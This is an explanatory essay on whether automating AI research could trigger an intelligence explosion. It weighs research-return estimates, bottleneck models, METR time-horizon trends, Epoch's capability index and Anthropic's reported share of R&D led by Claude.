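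One reason is that people can't always make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, if computers do 20% of the work and become a million times better, research effort rises 16-fold. But if every project must also pass through human steps that take 80% of the time, even infinitely fast computers make research only 25% faster. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate factor, alongside the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them. Intel's experience fits strong bottlenecks, since each new design tool moved the slow step somewhere else.

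Spending gives another way to estimate γ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company divides its research budget sensibly, a small percentage increase in any input raises research effort by that percentage times the input's share of the budget. Suppose a chip company spends 5% of its research money on computing. Getting twice as much computing for the same money would raise its research effort by about 3.5%, well short of the 14% it needs. γ could be small even if computers carried out nearly all the steps in a design, because automated steps tend to become cheap and so take up little of the budget.

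The measured r already includes some of the feedback, which is Tyler's objection in algebraic form. Bloom and colleagues divide research budgets by wages, so a better computer at the same price doesn't count as more research. Nobody has measured how much better computers already contribute, but if they contribute a γ of 0.1, then 0.19 is the additional amount needed and the true threshold is 0.29.

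Chan and colleagues point out that the data for chips count all research spending, so an r of 5 describes what happens when equipment and researchers grow together. Adding many machine researchers without adding laboratories or test equipment would achieve less.

Research budgets form a separate feedback loop, since better chips bring in sales that pay for more research. If all the growth in research effort had come from this loop, γ would have been exactly 0.19, the value that keeps growth steady. This may not be a coincidence, as Yudkowsky suggests that Intel could have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations for Moore's law, though he had no easy way to check.

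Manufacturing time limits how fast the feedback loop can run, even if machines do all the design work. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the loop's generation time, the time it takes to go round once, shrinks towards zero. A chip spends two to four months in the factory, so a loop that has to wait for each new chip can go round at most six times a year. Growth could still accelerate for a while if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

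The unit of A is also arbitrary. If A is processor performance instead of transistor count, Pollack's square-root rule halves r from 5.2 to 2.6 and doubles the threshold for γ to 0.38. This doesn't change the conclusion as long as γ is defined with the same unit, because γ doubles too and γ × r stays the same. But it is a mistake to take r from one measure and assume that research effort is proportional to that measure, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research.

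### AI software without factories

AI that improves AI software could make progress without waiting for new chips to be manufactured. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two systems, which write two papers a month. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling needs.

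| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Research gets harder in every row. In the last row, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and efficiency would reach infinity after eight months if nothing else intervened. In that row γ is 1 by construction, since doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. This assumption is much more natural for AI systems that do all the research than for chips that help human engineers.

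To find out which row is realistic, Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields, mostly based on how fast algorithms improved and how many people worked on them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
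| Programs that solve logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant of the algorithm estimates for advanced AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is very rough. It is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

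Most of these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Forethought allows for both and arrives at a best guess for r of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the example holds it fixed. In that range, progress could either speed up (r above 1) or slow down (r below 1). If the first doubling took a month, the next three would take 41, 55 and 74 days with an r of 0.7, or 19, 12 and 8 days with an r of 3. Even in the slower case, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

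### How solid is an r above one?

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1. Taking averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared.

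Their average for λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because in the standard version of the formula that Ord describes, researchers get in each other's way and λ can't exceed 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The difference in timing is modest, but such a high λ suggests that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from something else.

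Computing power is the obvious candidate, since it grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains otherwise. If other advances are similar, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues try to correct for this by counting the computing used in experiments as part of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort then both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1, which is on the border when γ is 1. They also estimate that γ × r is probably below 1 for today's AI, which still does only part of the research.

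Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Chan and colleagues point out that if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, greater efficiency doesn't remove the bottleneck, because it reduces the computing power needed for both by the same factor.

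Waiting for training would limit the pace of the software loop, much as waiting for factories limits the hardware loop. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and each generation would need one. But developers could shorten training runs, and it is much harder to shorten the time a factory takes. In Forethought's example, a developer could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

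Counting researchers is difficult too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also measure how cheaply developers can train a model, but the number of AI systems they can use as researchers depends directly on how cheaply they can run a model. Chan and colleagues don't know whether r is similar for training and running.

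The formula may fail when there are very many researchers. It implies that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks and combine the results. Some experiments must also wait for the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but an r estimated from the slow growth of human research is weak evidence about what millions of AI researchers could do.

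## What can past trends say about a coming intelligence transition?

Past trends can't show whether an intelligence transition is coming, or when, because people directed nearly all the research behind those trends. AI's own record is better evidence. On programming and mathematics tasks whose answers software can check, AI has improved faster since about 2024 than before. It is much less clear whether its progress has also sped up on other kinds of work, or whether AI's help with AI research will keep raising the pace.

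### Three ways to argue from the past

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a past trend. If transistor counts have doubled every two years for decades, they will probably double again in the next two. Anyone can test this method by forecasting the later part of a record from the earlier part alone, as Philippon did for productivity. Extrapolation works as long as whatever produced the trend keeps working the same way.

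Another argument is that AI is one more important technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. We can also test this argument against history, such as by looking at how long these technologies took to spread and how much they raised productivity. The slow switch of American factories to electric motors is one example. But only a handful of technologies are comparable, so the tests are weak.

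People who expect an intelligence transition usually argue that AI will change what produces technology. In the records for chips, crops, aircraft and whole economies, human researchers chose the problems and made most of the decisions. Historical data can test parts of this argument, such as how quickly research gets harder or how much automating some steps helped, but not the whole argument, because no earlier machine took over most of the thinking. The closest precedents are the two jumps in world growth that Hanson identifies, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

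A steady trend can still break. In Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar grew 33% to 53% a year from the 1940s to the 1980s, and a forecaster who extended that range would have missed the jump to 110%. An accelerating trend doesn't show when a break will come. Growth in computing seemed to be speeding up in 2000, but after 2005 the growth rate fell by more than half.

### How METR measures a time horizon

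The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects a model to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve:

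log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The parameter α is higher for more able models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where log₂ t equals α/β. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take about two hours for a person new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be quicker, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being about even on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

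### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 98% of the variation. METR also tried a hyperbolic curve, which fitted worse, so the data at that point favoured steady exponential growth.

Growth has since been faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the doubling times from METR's next set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The latest figure comes from METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues).

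| METR's tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| New, longer tasks added | reported November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

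Growth has accelerated compared with the trend since 2019, but it is harder to tell whether it is still accelerating. The figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, which is 107 to 161 days. A single change from one steady rate to a faster one would fit these figures about as well as a rate that keeps rising.

The difference matters mainly for long forecasts. The next table starts from 27 hours in November 2026, with 167 working hours to a month and 2,000 to a year.

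| Assumption | Months until a one-month horizon | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 9 | 17 |

The horizon in the last row becomes infinite after 36 months, but for the first nine months it is hard to distinguish from the horizon in the row above.

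These dates don't forecast an intelligence transition, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough for one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that people divide most year-long projects into smaller pieces. If AI can do the pieces and manage the division, an 80-hour horizon might be enough for software projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because team members benefit from understanding the whole project.

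The trend also depends on how much computing AI companies buy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional computing for the rest. Assuming that share still holds, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to almost eight if companies stopped adding computing.

### Tasks, models and the 50% threshold

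METR had to add longer tasks because the original ones had become too easy for the models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

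If the new tasks were easier for AI than old ones of the same length, measured horizons would have jumped when METR introduced them. But the new tasks would have to overstate horizons almost fourfold to account for all of the rise above the seven-month trend since March 2025. If they distort horizons at all, the published figures suggest that they understate them. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached almost 70 hours by November, instead of 27. Either the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, or the February estimate was too high.

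The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so progress in those years probably looked faster than it was, which would mean the later acceleration was larger than it looked.

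Errors in the human task times seem to affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this and other uncertainties. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. One untested source of bias is that METR's strongest engineers may have done the hardest tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

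The slope could also depend on which models METR measures. In August 2026 its list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A missing model that would have set a record changes the slope mainly if it was released near the start or end of the period. Changes in release delays could have a larger effect. If companies cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two over an 18-month period, the public would see 22 months of progress in 18. Growth would look about a fifth faster than it was, which is far too little to shorten the doubling time from seven months to 3.6.

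A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, but raising the threshold shortens the horizon much more than it changes the horizon's growth rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Toby Ord's finding that METR's data fit exponential decay, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. An AI model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about nine hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. All three would double at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. At the current pace, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

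A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR had people judge the whole result instead, AI's performance dropped substantially. The November report also included tasks that require judgement. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So 3.6 months is a doubling time for checkable technical work, and the rate for research as a whole is unknown.

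### One index from many benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

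Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test couldn't show whether AI progress had sped up once or was still speeding up. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on information technology.

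Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI repeated the test with a value for every day instead of one for each new model. Three measures, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics, still showed acceleration. WeirdML showed no sign of it. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training, but its early data cover only about a year.

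An index like this also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts it with temperature, where each additional degree is the same increase. Nobody knows whether the 20 points after GPT-5 are as large an improvement as the 20 points before it, and the bend could disappear if the scale were stretched differently. Time horizons have a more natural unit in hours, even if Nguyen and Fithian are right that equal proportional increases in hours aren't equally difficult.

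### A quarter of Anthropic's research

Faster progress would support the case for an intelligence transition more directly if AI were causing the speedup. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems sensible because Claude worked under human supervision and Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work.

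A model might overestimate Claude's contribution or give routine work too much weight, but if it made the same errors in both months, they would not explain such a large rise. The larger problem is that Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research gets. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% as slowly as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The share also grew more than 26-fold in six months, and it can't do so again because it can't exceed 100%.

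*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own research work probably explains most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

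### How much bottlenecks hold research back

The economist Benjamin Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research if people still had to do part of it. In his model, the pace of research is a kind of average of the speeds of all the necessary tasks, and slow tasks pull it down. His main example uses the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks both run at speed 1, their harmonic mean is 1. If one becomes a thousand times faster, the mean rises only to 2 / (1/1000 + 1), or just under 2.

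Jones assumes that machines initially account for a third of research spending and that research teams shift their budgets as machines improve. Suppose machines then become infinitely good at every task they perform. Progress per dollar speeds up by a factor of

(⅔ × h)⁻²

where h is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
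|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If AI can do only half of the machines' work, and the rest depends on telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, the figure in the first row falls to 1.44. Jones's standard for transformative AI is a tenfold speed-up. To reach it, AI must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is.

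His evidence for bottlenecks this strong comes partly from studies of research teams in hundreds of fields, though those studies compared people, not machines. He also gives an example from his own work: a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

Tom Davidson, who helped build the models of automated research that depend heavily on the value of r, thinks the METR assessment is evidence against strong bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that growth in research labour has sped up while growth in computing has not. If computing were already a tight limit, the extra labour would have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled in speed.

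This is a good argument against the most extreme bottleneck views, but not against Jones's example. Anthropic's 26% is close to the second row of the table, where the maximum speed-up is fourfold, so a twofold speed-up is well within the limit. The table also gives some support to people who expect a break in the trend. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises the maximum speed-up 25-fold, and Anthropic's estimated share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Jones expects very large gains where nearly all the work is thinking, as in software design, and much smaller ones in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development.

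Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. Shortages of computing power could still slow progress later. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### From laboratories to the rest of the economy

Faster AI research does not immediately speed up progress elsewhere. Jones points to a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each research field and slow sectors then hold back the whole economy. He adds that a much smaller change would still matter, because productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would raise living standards about 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

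Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect people and organizations to limit the pace of change in society more than AI's capabilities do. They call AI transformative and take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove the obstacles to using new capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and METR's results on judgement tasks fit that view.

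The historical record supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that organizations change slowly. Chip companies show the same pattern today, as many use AI in verification but few have integrated it much. But this evidence concerns the use of a technology, and an AI company can apply a better model to its own research without waiting for hospitals or carmakers to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the economy even if AI research speeds up dramatically. Their argument applies more strongly to a full intelligence transition, because laboratories and companies in every field would have to adopt AI, including many that change slowly.

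### How recent forecasts have fared

Some close observers of AI have recently underestimated it. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized, and was improving faster too. Cotra used the word "again" in the title of her post to admit that she had made the same mistake before.

Expectations of fast AI progress have also proved too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached just over two hours. Progress that year was probably somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

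Cotra's experience shows how hard it is to correct for such errors. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, close to her January forecast. The old and new tasks aren't equivalent, so a forecast's score can depend heavily on the test, and her March guess may yet prove right for the kind of task she had in mind.

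Three people's experiences are too few to show that forecasters in general are too cautious about AI. They also cover short periods, so they are weak evidence about the longer run. Kurzweil projected computing power when it was growing unusually fast, and his figures proved far too high.
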